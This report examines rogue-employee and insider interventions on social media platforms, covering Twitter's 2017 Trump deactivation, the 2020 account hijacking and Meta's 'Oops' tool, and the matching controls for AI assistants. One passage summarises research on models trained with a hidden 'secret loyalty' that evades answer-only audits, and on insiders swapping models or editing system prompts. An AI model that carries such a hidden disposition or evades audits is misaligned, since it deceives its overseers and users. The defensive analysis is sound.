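# Rogue-employee interventions on social media platforms and what they suggest about AI assistants

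## How staff can change accounts, feeds and AI assistants

A social media company's staff can change nearly every part of its platform while it runs. They suspend accounts, correct records, and adjust or replace the software that assembles each user's feed of posts, nearly always as part of their job. The term "rogue-employee intervention" usually refers to an employee using this power for a private purpose, such as silencing a user or promoting a friend. Companies that offer AI assistants, which use large language models to answer users in conversation, employ people with comparable power over the answers.

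A *unilateral change* is a change to a live service that one person makes or orders without the independent approval such changes normally need. An *unauthorised change* is one that the company's rules did not allow that person to make. Many incidents are both, but an owner who overrules the reviewers may be acting unilaterally without breaking the rules.

### A post, from upload to feed

Suppose a baker posts a photograph of a loaf on Perch, a fictional platform. The software stores the picture, caption, author and time in a database. An engineer with *production access*, the ability to change the live database, code or settings directly, could rewrite the caption there, and readers would think the baker wrote the new words.

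The platform's software then selects posts for each user's feed. X, formerly Twitter, published much of its feed software in 2023 and a major update in 2025, so outsiders can study how this works. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the process backwards from the finished feed through roughly 615,000 lines of code. When a user opens X's For You feed, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the user is to like, repost or otherwise engage with each remaining post. A weighted sum of those predictions, after some adjustments, gives the *ranking score*, which determines whether and how high the post appears. Further filters, where X has switched them on, remove posts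 with labels such as spam or gore. Finally, the software adds advertisements and suggested accounts.

Staff can intervene at every one of these stages, but some are easier to change than others. The 48-hour limit is written into the code, so changing it means releasing new code. The 30 weights in the sum are all zero in the published version, and X supplies the real values from settings that take effect while the service runs and can differ between groups of users. On Perch, an engineer who could edit such settings might give the baker a *boost* without touching the code. A boost is a manual rule that raises the ranking score or guaranteed views of a chosen post or account.

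A less obvious way to change a feed is to edit the lists and labels its code uses. The 2025 update to X's code added extra routes into the feed for content in an internal "evergreen" table. Bekavac and Mayer found that these routes were off by default, but could not tell from the release whether X had turned them on or how posts get into the table. Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, labels posts as spam or low quality, and the published code defines neither term. Anyone who could reword those definitions could change what the filters remove without changing the filters.

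New code usually goes through more checks. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a change typically goes through review by another engineer, automated tests and a staged release, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). But the paper is mainly about a system that lets some changes skip the human reviewer. The system had processed about 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 of them into service. For changes that people write, the default setting admits only the 5 per cent with the lowest predicted risk, and a language model also reads each one. Changes that the system had reviewed were reversed less often, and caused production incidents less often, than the rest. Those figures mainly count accidents, which are also what the risk score predicts, so they give little idea of how the system would handle a small, tidy change that an engineer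 wrote deliberately to boost particular content.

### An account, from sign-up to suspension

When the baker signed up, Perch created a second kind of entry, an account record, which holds an email address, a scrambled password, a verification status and a history of penalties. Some of these details also affect the feed. On X, the author's paid verification is an input to the ranking model, so even a small edit to an account record could change how widely the account's posts are shown. The weight given to verification cannot be determined from the published code.

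Platforms enforce their rules with both staff and automated tools, and *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) notes that moderators must often decide a case within seconds. Software that detects a fake profile may delete it. Some platforms instead use escalating penalties for repeat offenders, and *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes two such systems. YouTube starts with a warning, then temporarily restricts posting with each "strike", and removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days. Facebook also starts with a warning, then blocks particular features, then restricts posting for increasingly long periods.

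An *admin tool*, the internal software staff use to view, suspend, restore or alter users' accounts, may let a worker skip the ladder. A Perch support worker opens the baker's record, picks "impersonation" from a menu and presses a button. Staff use the same button for real impostors, and the software cannot distinguish the two uses. A worker can also do subtler harm by replacing the email address on the account. The next password-reset message then goes to the new address, and whoever reads it can take over the account.

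### The same points in an AI assistant

Support staff can suspend users' accounts on AI assistants much as they can on social media platforms. Other staff powers are specific to assistants and affect their answers. The most accessible is control of the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, which an assistant receives with every conversation. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) describe several levels of such instructions. The rules of the company that built the model take priority, followed by those of any business that builds a product on it, and then by the user's preferences. Most model companies keep their system prompts confidential and can revise them at short notice. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users cannot inspect or modify the levels above their own.

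Suppose Perch offers an assistant called Wren, and an employee adds a line to its system prompt telling it to recommend the baker whenever anyone asks about bread. Every conversation from then on includes the line, but its effect on Wren's answers is less certain. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about how reliably such instructions control a model. A multiplier in a feed does the same arithmetic each time, whereas a sentence in a prompt may have no effect on some relevant questions and change the answers to others that the employee never considered.

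Many assistants also have filters that screen a question before the assistant composes an answer. *chATLAS* (2026) describes a simple one in an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN. A first call to a language model only classifies the question, and questions outside the assistant's subject get a fixed reply. If this step fails, the question goes through anyway, because the designers wanted the service to keep answering. That is reasonable for a physics assistant, but it also means that if someone disabled such a filter, the service would still appear to work normally.

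The operator also decides which model answers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), summarising OpenAI's documentation, describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each conversation. An employee could change the answers by altering the routing or replacing a model, without editing the prompt. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call a hostile replacement a model swap. They recommend that developers compare the running model's checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, with the one they recorded when they approved it.

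The deepest changes staff can make are to a model's training. Developers finish a model on smaller sets of examples that they mostly keep private, so tampering with those examples generally requires somebody inside the company, as Banerjee and Aarne observe. The most serious result they consider is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition trained into a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to have a limited form of secret loyalty, including some for which planted examples made up only about 3 per cent of the training data. Its main finding is that audits that rely only on a model's answers can miss the loyalty. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading companies have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders,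 such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

| Layer | On a platform | In an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Single account | Suspend, restore or alter it with an admin tool | Suspend or restore it with an admin tool |
| Stored content | Edit or delete a post in the database | Edit or delete a saved conversation |
| Live settings | Ranking weights, boosts, lists of favoured content | System prompt |
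| Filters | Labels and rules that remove posts | Checks on questions and answers |
| Choice of model | Which model scores posts | Which model answers, and how the router picks it |
| Training | Examples that shape the ranking model | Examples that shape the assistant's model |
| Released code | The program that assembles the feed | The program that joins prompt, filters and model |

### Five questions for any incident

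1. **Who acted?** The name in the records may belong to an employee, a contractor, or somebody whose password an intruder has stolen. Security researchers often count contractors, business partners and even former employees as insiders, as Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018), in *Insight into Insiders and IT*, report in their survey of the field.
2. **Were they allowed to?** This has two halves: whether the company had given the person the access, and whether its rules permitted this particular use of it.
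3. **Which layer did they change?** The answer tells an investigator which records to ask for. Admin-tool records will be of no help if somebody edited the database directly.
4. **How many people did it reach?** Suspending the baker affects the baker and her followers. A ranking weight or a system prompt can touch every user at once. For feeds, researchers speak of *amplification*, meaning how much more often a post or account appears in the ranked feed than in one ordered by time.
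5. **Was it visible, and could the company reverse it?** A suspended user notices within hours. A user whose posts have slipped down other people's feeds may never find out, and restoring the old setting does not give back the readers lost in between.

Cases fall into four kinds, based on the answers about identity and permission. The other three questions are about how much damage was done and how hard it will be to find, and the answers vary widely within each kind.

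A Perch engineer who has production access to repair the database could use it to rewrite a critic's comment. This would break Perch's rules, which let nobody edit users' words. The edit would reach few people, the critic might well notice it, and an engineer with a backup could undo it. Perch could prevent such edits by giving her repair tools that do not open the text of comments.

A support worker who suspends his former landlord's account for "impersonation" is misusing a tool he is allowed to use. His job includes suspending impostors, so it is his reason that breaks the rules. Narrowing his access would not help much, since he needs the tool for his work. One taxonomy in the survey by Homoliak and colleagues rates this sort of misuse the hardest to detect, because the person has legitimate access and uses it for an improper purpose.

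Suppose a stranger finds a contractor's Perch password in a leaked file, logs in to the admin tool and redirects a singer's account to a new email address. The stranger is an outsider using stolen staff access, but Perch's records show the contractor's name. The survey distinguishes "masqueraders", who act under another person's credentials, from "traitors", who use their own. It adds that one person can be both, because an employee may use legitimate access to obtain a colleague's credentials.

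Finally, Perch's chief executive favours a plan for a new bridge and has an engineer add a line praising the plan to Wren's system prompt, without the usual review. The change is unilateral either way, but it is authorised only if company policy gives her the last word on the prompt rather than requiring a reviewer for everyone. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether such a change is authorised. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review of what they did.

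"Rogue employee" fits the engineer and the support worker. It doesn't fit the contractor unless he sold his password, since he may have done nothing worse than choose a poor one. It doesn't fit the bridge case either, because the employee who typed the line was following instructions from the person who runs the company. It also doesn't fit an honest mistake, such as a moderator suspending the wrong one of two similar names, though that can do the same harm to the user. A company can't tell whether the term applies until it knows who acted and whether they had permission.

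### Three basic controls

*Two-person approval* means that a sensitive action takes effect only after a second authorised person agrees. The landlord's suspension would wait until a colleague had looked at the evidence, and the stranger with one stolen password would need a second one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, calls for two-person approval in critical operations on the most sensitive models. The rule depends on the second person's independence, which is doubtful when the request comes from the chief executive.

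An *audit log* is a record of who did what, and when, in an internal system. It stops nothing by itself, but it lets an investigator reconstruct what someone did and may deter people who know about it. If the log is tamper-evident, anyone who checks it can also detect later edits, deletions or gaps. Logs can also lose records by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which several processes wrote to a log at once, and the log silently lost 9.66 per cent of records with two writers and 31.32 per cent with eight.

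*Rollback* means returning a system to its state before a change. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company partly automates it. A change goes first to a small group of machines. Software compares them with machines still running the old version and usually restores that version if a check fails. Every service starts with default checks on processor load, memory, crashes and errors, and most teams never modify them. Boosting one account would probably not change any of these measurements, so unless someone had added a check on which accounts were gaining views, a person would have to notice the boost before anyone could roll it back.

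## Stopping one support worker from removing an account: Trump's Twitter account in 2017

On the evening of 2 November 2017, Donald Trump's personal Twitter account, @realDonaldTrump, went offline for 11 minutes. Trump was in his first year as president and used the account, which had nearly 42 million followers, to announce policy. A contractor on his last day at Twitter had started the deactivation using access that came with his job.

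### The order of events

Bahtiyar Duysak worked in Twitter's Trust and Safety division in San Francisco, where he handled reports from users. He later told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that an alert arrived near the end of his last shift because somebody had reported Trump's account. According to the TechCrunch passage that Rios (2017) quotes, he "put the wheels in motion to deactivate it", closed his computer and left the building.

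The account stayed up for some time after that. Fortune's *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump's Account* (2017) reports a gap of hours, which it says neither Duysak nor TechCrunch explained. According to BNN, a Canadian business channel, users began to notice that the account was missing shortly before 7 p.m., and it was back by 7:03. If those are Eastern times, as they appear to be, it was about 4 p.m. in San Francisco, so Duysak must have finished early for hours to have passed. *Trump's account was deactivated after years of employees warning Twitter* (Newton, The Verge, 2017) places the outage shortly before 10 p.m. Eastern, closer to the time of Twitter's second public statement.

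Visitors saw a message that the user did not exist. Koerner and Warzel pointed out in *A Twitter Employee Shut Down Trump's Account On Their Last Day* that a suspended account shows a different error page. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, explained the difference between suspension and deactivation at a conference the following week, which Zeitlin covered in *Twitter CEO Dorsey*. Dorsey said deactivation deleted nothing and left the account for its owner to reactivate, "and he reactivated it". Twitter's statement on the night said only that the account had "since been restored", so it is not quite clear whether Trump's side or Twitter's staff restored it.

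Twitter's explanation changed quickly. At 8:05 p.m. it blamed "human error" by an employee who had "inadvertently" deactivated the account. Two hours later, according to the Benton Institute's *Rogue Twitter employee deactivated President Trump's personal account on last day*, it said a customer support employee had done it on their last day. On Friday the New York Times reported that the person was a contractor. Its sources, according to the Washington Times (2017), were current and former Twitter employees who had been briefed on the matter. Dorsey still called him "an employee" the next week.

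### What Duysak said, and what nobody has confirmed

TechCrunch found Duysak in Germany and published his version of events at the end of November. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed his identity to BuzzFeed News, whose article *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President's Twitter Account* also reported that he had been in the job for about four months through the staffing company Pro Unlimited.

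Duysak's intentions are harder to establish. He called the deactivation a "mistake" and said he had not thought the account would actually go down. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) quotes him as saying "I didn't break any rules". The phrase "throwaway gesture" is TechCrunch's, not his. A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral in 2020 called the episode "an act of rebellion" but gave no evidence of his motive. The most charitable reading is that Duysak started a routine process on a reported account and assumed that a later step would stop it. A less charitable one is that he knew what the button did and pressed it because he was leaving. What he told TechCrunch is compatible with either reading.

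It is also unclear whether Duysak broke Twitter's rules. Twitter had given him the access, but a user's complaint is only a reason to look at an account, and Dorsey said that it "should never have been possible" for one person to deactivate this one. Dorsey was criticizing the system more than finding fault with Duysak. When reporters asked whether the worker had violated its rules, Twitter would not comment (White, 2017, *Twitter under huge pressure to explain how one of its employees silenced*).

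Of the missing details, the reason for the gap of several hours matters most to anyone designing controls. A former senior employee told BuzzFeed News that deactivation took "one click if you have the rights to access the tool", which should not take hours. The reported timing may be wrong, or Duysak's action may have gone into a queue and been completed by another person or an automated process. If it was queued, Twitter already had a second step between the worker and the president's account, that step failed, and the former employee's remark described only part of the process.

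### Why an ordinary support tool reached the president

A former employee told Vice that support staff and other teams all used Twitter's "user admin panel". Koerner and Warzel's source said that "a lot" of employees could suspend an account and that fewer, in the hundreds, could deactivate one. According to Newton, many of the support staff with high-level privileges were contractors in the Philippines and Singapore.

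Twitter had a good reason to give support staff this power, since somebody has to act fast when an intruder takes over a prominent account. In 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, took over the Associated Press's account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Vice cites a Bloomberg estimate that the post erased $136 billion of stock market value in three minutes. Support staff therefore most need to act quickly on the same accounts where a rogue worker can do the most harm.

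Reuters' *Twitter employee briefly shuts Trump account, putting controls in question* reports that, according to people familiar with Twitter's operations, staff could not post from a user's account or view a password. This reassured some commentators, who had imagined a contractor declaring war in the president's name. But the limit may have been weaker than it sounded, because by 2020, at least, staff could use the support tool to change the email address that receives password resets, according to CNN's *How the massive Twitter hack may have happened* (2020). That is enough to take over an account and post from it.

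Twitter knew staff might misuse the tool. Former employees told Newton that people had "dropped the mic" before, deleting accounts or handing out verification badges on their last day. The company had caught these incidents quickly, and none had become public. Koerner and Warzel's source said staff had discussed a "2 keys" rule for verified or high-profile accounts, which Twitter never implemented.

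A 2017 Wall Street Journal report, cited in *Trump's Twitter account has extra protections* (Peters, 2020), doesn't fit this picture. According to the Journal, Twitter had already cut the number of employees who could access Trump's account after his inauguration. The New York Times had reported that hundreds could disable the accounts of "Very Important Tweeters." Both reports could be true if the restriction covered only Trump's account. But then a temporary contractor four months into the job either was in the restricted group, which suggests that Twitter wasn't very selective, or could deactivate the account in a way the restriction didn't cover.

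### Ending access before the last shift

This control would have stopped Duysak that day. Twitter did cut off people who left, but Duysak worked until the last hour before his computer access was due to end, and he kept all his powers until then. One former employee told Newton that the best a company could do was restrict access to as few people as possible and "make the repercussions really harsh". But dismissal is not much of a threat to somebody who is already leaving.

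It would also have sacrificed very little work. A full-time worker does roughly 85 shifts in four months, so giving up one loses just over 1 per cent of the work. The loss is smaller if the worker spends the last day recommending decisions for a colleague to carry out. With agency staff, the agency also needs to tell the company the end date in good time, since the company's own personnel records may not include the contractor.

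Removing access early works better against impulse than against planning, because a worker can see it coming. Someone who knows that his access ends on Thursday can act on Wednesday, and someone who plans to resign can act before telling anyone. Duysak's version of events, in which a report happened to arrive near the end of his last shift, sounds much more like impulse.

### Special handling for prominent accounts

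Twitter could instead have taken certain accounts out of the ordinary queue, so that only a small, experienced team could suspend or deactivate them. This would have worked on any day Duysak chose, as long as the team excluded recent contractors. By 2020, Twitter's tool could similarly limit which accounts a worker could open, based on their role. CNN gave the example of a worker who supports journalists and might be unable to access other users' accounts.

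The team would need to be on call at all hours, because accounts can be hijacked outside San Francisco working hours. If it responded slowly, a hacked presidential account might stay live longer than under the old system. Some former employees still thought the change was worth that risk. One told Newton that "someone in Singapore" should not be making a "3-second decision" about suspending a verified account.

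Special handling can also unfairly favour the users who receive it. Meta ran a programme called cross-check, which gave posts by listed users extra human review before removal. *Meta's cross-check program*, a 2022 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that Meta had chosen those users largely according to its business interests. Their posts stayed up during this review, which could take more than five days on average. Reviewers could then apply the full range of exceptions in Meta's rules, which ordinary users' posts were much less likely to receive. Journalists and civil society groups lacked the clear route onto the lists that government leaders had.

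Twitter could have avoided much of this by restricting only the removal of whole accounts. Cross-check slowed down decisions about individual posts, but limiting who may deactivate @realDonaldTrump need not delay the removal of individual tweets. Dorsey insisted that Twitter held every account to "the same standards, the same rules and the same policies", and a separate team could still apply the same rules. Outsiders would struggle to check whether it did, though. Meta could not show the Oversight Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its normal ones.

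### Two-person approval

A second reviewer would probably have stopped the deactivation, since a colleague would be unlikely to approve removing the president's account without asking why. Joseph Lorenzo Hall, chief technologist at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, told Reuters that Twitter should require two-person controls for certain high-profile accounts. Reviewers who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them, but even a tired reviewer would have noticed Trump's name.

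The difficulty is again emergencies. A company might let one worker freeze new posts while leaving the account and its history visible, and require two people for anything more. That would contain a hijacker about as well as removing the account. A rogue worker could still stop a president from posting for a few minutes, but could not remove his account alone. This would be better than letting one worker take any action for a short period, with the action lapsing unless a second person confirms it. If that period had been 15 minutes, the rule would have allowed the outage that occurred.

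No large platform could apply the rule to everything. When the Oversight Board studied cross-check, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. Account removals are rarer, but requiring a second person for each would still slow down the removal of spammers and impostors, so a company would pick the accounts that get one. This would be unfair in a different way from cross-check, because prominent users would be protected against both malice and error, while a small business whose account one worker had wrongly removed would have to rely on an appeal. Chris Calabrese, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Politico that a good way of disputing such decisions is more important for the average user than for Trump (Hendel, *Trump Twitter Takedown Brings More Grief for Silicon Valley*).

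### A delay before deactivation takes effect

If the reported timing is right, Twitter already had a delay of several hours, intended or not, but it didn't prevent the removal. A delay helps only if someone learns of the pending action and can cancel it. If Twitter had alerted the account's owner and a senior team, one of them would very likely have objected before the account went down.

A delay does little harm when the complaint is about something like an inactive account or an old username. It matters more when the account is doing harm, because a scammer, for example, can keep collecting money during the delay. The company therefore has to exempt emergencies, but the worker who wants to remove an account is usually also the one who selects the reason. A rogue worker would choose "hacked" to avoid the delay. The company could require a second person to confirm the emergency, but then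 the delay would add little to two-person approval.

Delay also works better against some powers than others. Owners can act on a warning that their account will go offline at six o'clock, but if the worker has already changed the contact address, the warning may go to the wrong person.

### Fast restoration

Restoring the account was the one control that clearly worked. The account was back about an hour before Twitter gave its first explanation and about three hours before its second. Staff did not need to know who had deactivated it, or why, to restore it. It helped that deactivation was reversible and had left the account's contents in place.

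A reversal this fast depends on someone noticing the removal. Journalists and millions of followers were watching Trump's account, and they raised the alarm within minutes. An ordinary user might have needed days to persuade Twitter that a worker had removed their account for no reason. To give every user the same protection, a company would have to tell owners promptly when staff remove their accounts and employ enough people to handle the appeals.

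Restoring accounts interferes little with moderation, although the power to do so needs limits because a worker could use it to bring back a user whom the company had banned. Restoration also doesn't prevent harm that happens before the account returns. The eleven-minute loss of Trump's account did no obvious damage, but false tweets from it over the same period could have done much more, as the three-minute Associated Press incident in 2013 suggests.

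For a company in Twitter's position, the obvious first step was to remove departing workers' high-impact powers before their last shift, since the company would lose only about a day's work from each. Requiring two people to approve actions on a short, published list of accounts would have been stronger protection, because it would also have guarded against a worker who planned ahead.

### What Twitter changed

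The day after the outage, Twitter announced that it had "implemented safeguards to prevent this from happening again" but said it would not share all the details. It also declined to tell Reuters how many employees could suspend an account. At the end of November, a spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had taken "a number of steps", again without naming them. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Twitter had adopted the two-key rule, narrowed access or done something else.

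The next evidence came in July 2020, when outsiders got into Twitter's internal tools and hijacked the accounts of Obama, Joe Biden and other prominent people, but not Trump's. The New York Times, as quoted by Trusted Reviews, reported that his account "got extra protection after past incidents", citing a senior administration official and a Twitter employee, both anonymous. Fortune (2020) later reported that Twitter itself had said certain VIP accounts had extra protections. The White House press secretary said the attacks had not jeopardised Trump's account, according to The Washington Times (2020).

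Trump's account probably had some additional protection by then, but it is much less certain that this protection saved it. Peters noted that nobody had established whether the attackers targeted his account, and that Twitter may have put some of the limits in place before Duysak's last day. The reports do not describe the protection, so we cannot tell from them which of the controls Twitter chose.

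Twitter's remedy seems to have been narrow. Obama was a former president and Biden a presidential candidate, so any sensible list of sensitive accounts would have included both. Either Twitter gave their accounts the same protection as Trump's and the protection failed, or for nearly three years it protected the account whose removal had embarrassed it while leaving comparable ones exposed to the same tool.

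## Limiting who holds account tools and live access

Attackers want logins that can change any user's account, and the more people who hold one, the easier it is to find someone careless or corrupt. In a complaint announced in 2010, years before a contractor removed Trump's account, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Twitter had given almost all its employees administrative control of the service between 2006 and 2009. They could reset a user's password, read private tweets and send tweets in the user's name. In January 2009 an intruder ran a program that guessed one employee's password, a common dictionary word, then reset users' passwords and posted some of the new ones on a website. Other intruders used those to send false tweets, including one from Barack Obama's account.

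Twitter was still small, so "almost all" probably meant dozens of people rather than hundreds. But nearly every employee's password opened every account, so one weak password could expose them all. By 2020, Bloomberg reported, as many as 1,500 employees and outside partners could use tools that reset accounts.

### The Twitter hijacking of July 2020

The hijacking began with phone calls. New York State's Department of Financial Services, which regulates several of the cryptocurrency firms whose accounts the hackers took, investigated the hijacking. Cooley (2020), in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*, reports that the callers claimed to work in Twitter's information technology department and that four employees gave them their login details. Dark Reading's *Twitter Hack Analysis Drives Calls for Greater Security Regulation*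 adds that the callers offered help with Twitter's virtual private network, the secure connection that staff use from home. The offer was plausible because the connection often failed after the company switched to remote work.

Twitter required a second proof of identity as well as a password, but this did not stop the callers. They sent employees to a fake login page and used what they typed there to log in to the real one. Twitter's system then sent each employee a request to confirm the login, and some confirmed it.

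According to Twitter's statement of 30 July, the first employees the callers deceived could not use the account tools. The callers used those employees' logins to read Twitter's internal websites and learn how the tools worked and which staff had them, then deceived some of those staff too. Counting only the staff who had the tools would therefore have understated how many employees could let an intruder reach the tools.

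Much of what is known about the next stage comes from two federal agents seeking arrest warrants. A week after the attack, Gambaryan (2020), in *Criminal Complaint*, set out the case against an alleged broker. Montgomery (2021), in *Criminal Complaint*, set out the case against an alleged buyer, who later pleaded guilty. Both agents' claims were allegations, but they relied heavily on seized chat messages and payment records.

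A Florida teenager calling himself "Kirk#5270" falsely told buyers "I work for Twitter" and sent them pictures of its admin tool as proof. He replaced the email address on an account with the buyer's so that the buyer could take it over. The broker advertised an email change for $250 and a whole account for $2,500 to $3,000. One buyer agreed to pay $10,000 for a single account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*. The teenager told investigators that he and his partners had earned about $40,000 this way.

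The first accounts taken were obscure ones with short, rare names that collectors prize, such as @L and @w. Gambaryan found that the broker and the seller were discussing takeovers from about 7:16 a.m. Eastern time on 15 July, and had discussed at least 50 usernames by 2 p.m. Owners could do little to protect themselves. The person who looked after one stolen account, @6, said it had two-factor authentication on, but somebody with the admin tool could bypass that.

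Around 4 p.m. the hijackers moved on to cryptocurrency exchanges and celebrities. They used the accounts of Elon Musk, Joe Biden, Apple and others to promise to double any bitcoin that readers sent. The main bitcoin address received 415 transfers worth $117,457.58. Twitter said the hijackers had targeted about 130 accounts. They tweeted from 45 of them, may have read the private messages of 36, and downloaded the data of eight others.

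According to Montgomery, one of the seller's helpers told investigators that a would-be buyer had asked about Trump's account. That shows there was demand for the account, but it doesn't show whether the account's extra protection kept anyone out.

Some of the hackers told Vice that they had paid an insider. Twitter's 15 July statement instead described an attack on "some of our employees with access to internal systems and tools", and the New York investigators also described employees who had been fooled. The evidence better supports the view that the hackers tricked employees. They had good reason to invent an insider, since buyers would trust a seller who seemed to work at Twitter.

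### Meta's "Oops" tool

Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* summarises a 2022 Wall Street Journal investigation. The Journal's sources said Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen workers in about a year for taking over users' accounts. Some had allegedly accepted thousands of dollars in bribes from outsiders. The workers included security guards whom Meta hired through a contractor, Allied Universal.

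Some Meta workers used an internal tool called "Oops", which let them report that somebody had lost access to a Facebook or Instagram account so that Meta's community support team could restore it. Meta intended the tool for rare cases, such as those involving public figures and workers' relatives, but workers filed about 22,000 requests in 2017 and 50,270 in 2020, when the average was roughly 138 a day.

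With Oops, workers already had to go through a second person to reach an account, and the form asked where the request had come from. These safeguards weren't enough, probably because the support team had to rely largely on what the worker told them. A colleague asked to deactivate a president's account can refuse as soon as they see the name. But to refuse a false recovery request, they have to know who really owns the account, and a dishonest worker can lie convincingly about that.

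The security guards are harder to explain. If they used Oops themselves, Meta had apparently opened it to people who didn't need it for their jobs. The exception for relatives may be the reason, because it made the support tool more like a staff perk, which is hard to deny to anyone on site.

"Hijacking" may also cover two different acts. The Journal interviewed companies that charged users for access to insiders who would retrieve accounts against Meta's rules. Some of their customers were presumably thieves, but others may have been rightful owners who had given up on the official process. The worker broke the rules and took money in both cases, but a user lost an account only when the customer was a thief. Engadget does not separate the two, so some of the more than two dozen disciplined workers may not have helped steal an account. The number of thefts could also be much higher than the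 number of workers, since one worker can sell many accounts.

Meta's spokesperson said the company would keep taking "appropriate action" against people who sell fraudulent services.

### The arithmetic of access

Suppose 1,000 people at Perch, the fictional platform, can use the account tool, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them misuses it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Perch therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one misuse that year. If only 50 people can use the tool, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

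The 0.1 per cent figure is only an illustration. If the true figure were 1 per cent, Perch would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one misuse a year even with only 50 holders. Whatever the true figure, going from 1,000 holders to 50 cuts the expected number of misuses by a factor of 20, as long as the people who keep access are no more likely to misuse it than those who lost it.

Organised bribery violates the independence assumption, because one broker can tempt many workers at once. Suppose a broker targets Perch in one year out of ten. Each holder has a 1 per cent chance of accepting an offer that year, and nobody misuses the tool in the other nine. Each holder's average risk is still 0.1 per cent a year, but the results are quite different.

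| | 1,000 holders | 50 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any misuse in a year, holders independent | 63% | 5% |
| Chance of any misuse in a year, with an occasional broker | 10% | 4% |
| Average number of misuses in a year, either way | 1 | 0.05 |
| Average number of misuses in a year when the broker comes | 10 | 0.5 |

With the broker, cutting the number of holders reduces the chance of a bad year much less, from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. It still greatly reduces the size of the problem, because in a bad year Perch would expect ten corrupt workers with the large group and probably none or one with the small group. A company that judged its controls by how often incidents happened would miss most of that benefit.

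The broker might also work harder on the 50 who remain. Perch would return to 63 per cent only if each of them became about 20 times as likely to misuse the tool. Ordinary grudges or curiosity seem unlikely to cause that increase, but bribery seems more likely to, since a broker with fewer people to approach can offer each of them more.

Phone calls like those to Twitter's staff are a different problem, because the caller can keep trying. If each call had a 5 per cent chance of success, a caller who called all 50 holders would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless someone who refused reported the call. Perch would need to limit what someone could do with a stolen login, as well as reduce how many are stolen.

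Limiting access also leaves fewer people to do the work. If each took half an hour, Oops's 138 daily requests would have occupied fewer than ten people on eight-hour shifts, so Meta could have given them to a small, trained team. Users with no contact at Meta presumably make many more requests. If a company shrinks the team that helps these users without speeding up its work, people who have lost their accounts wait longer.

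A thief can use the account during that wait. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Moody Leads AGs Calling on Meta to Protect Users' Accounts*, describes scammers who break into accounts and change the passwords to lock the owners out. Forty state attorneys general called on Meta to deal with the rise in such takeovers. Slow recovery also brings customers to the brokers, so a company that restricts its tools without improving its official recovery process may increase the demand for bribes.

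### Temporary access

Most support workers don't need the account tool all the time. *Design for Least Privilege*, a guide by Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, recommends granting sensitive access only for a limited period, such as an on-call shift, or when a worker asks for it. At any moment, fewer workers then have a login that would give a thief access to the tool.

Limiting access to the hours when a worker needs it can greatly reduce the risk from stolen passwords. If somebody who recovers accounts for ten hours a week can open the tool only during those hours, a thief with that person's password is locked out for about 94 per cent of the week. But a bribed worker can wait for the next shift, and the contractor who deactivated Trump's account did so while on shift.

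An intruder who has taken over a worker's login can also request access, so Barrett and colleagues suggest combining temporary access with another check, such as a colleague's approval. For very risky actions, they also describe a system that shows the proposed change on the worker's separately secured phone and waits for the worker to accept it. This might have helped Twitter, because an employee who had just confirmed what looked like a routine login might have hesitated at a message about changing the email address on Joe Biden's account. A dishonest employee would accept the change, however, and they state that this check alone gives no protection against insiders.

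Limiting access affects locked-out users mostly by delaying help when nobody with access is on shift. A company can reduce these delays by keeping a few people with access on duty at all hours, as with a special team for prominent accounts, but those people then become the obvious targets.

### A reason for each use

CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, New Zealand government guidance, advises organisations to tie any administrative access to an action the person needs to take, and to record that justification so that somebody can review it later. The weakness is that the justification can be false, since a Perch worker with no valid reason to enter a singer's account can still type "owner locked out".

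A worker's reason for opening a record is much more useful if software can check it. Barrett and colleagues describe how a company might introduce such checks in stages. At first, a customer service worker can open records only while assigned an open ticket. Later, the worker can open only the record of the customer on the ticket, for a limited time and with the customer's approval. The software also confirms that the ticket is real, so a worker cannot get in by typing a random number.

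A rule like this could have slowed the 2020 hijackers considerably. Musk and Apple had not asked Twitter to change their email addresses, so there should have been no tickets for the tool to match. Besides stealing a login, the intruders would have had to file a false request for each account.

False requests are easy to make, though. A broker can write to support posing as the owner of the account he wants, then tell the bribed worker which ticket to pick up. The worker's action is then tied to a real ticket, even though the request in it is false.

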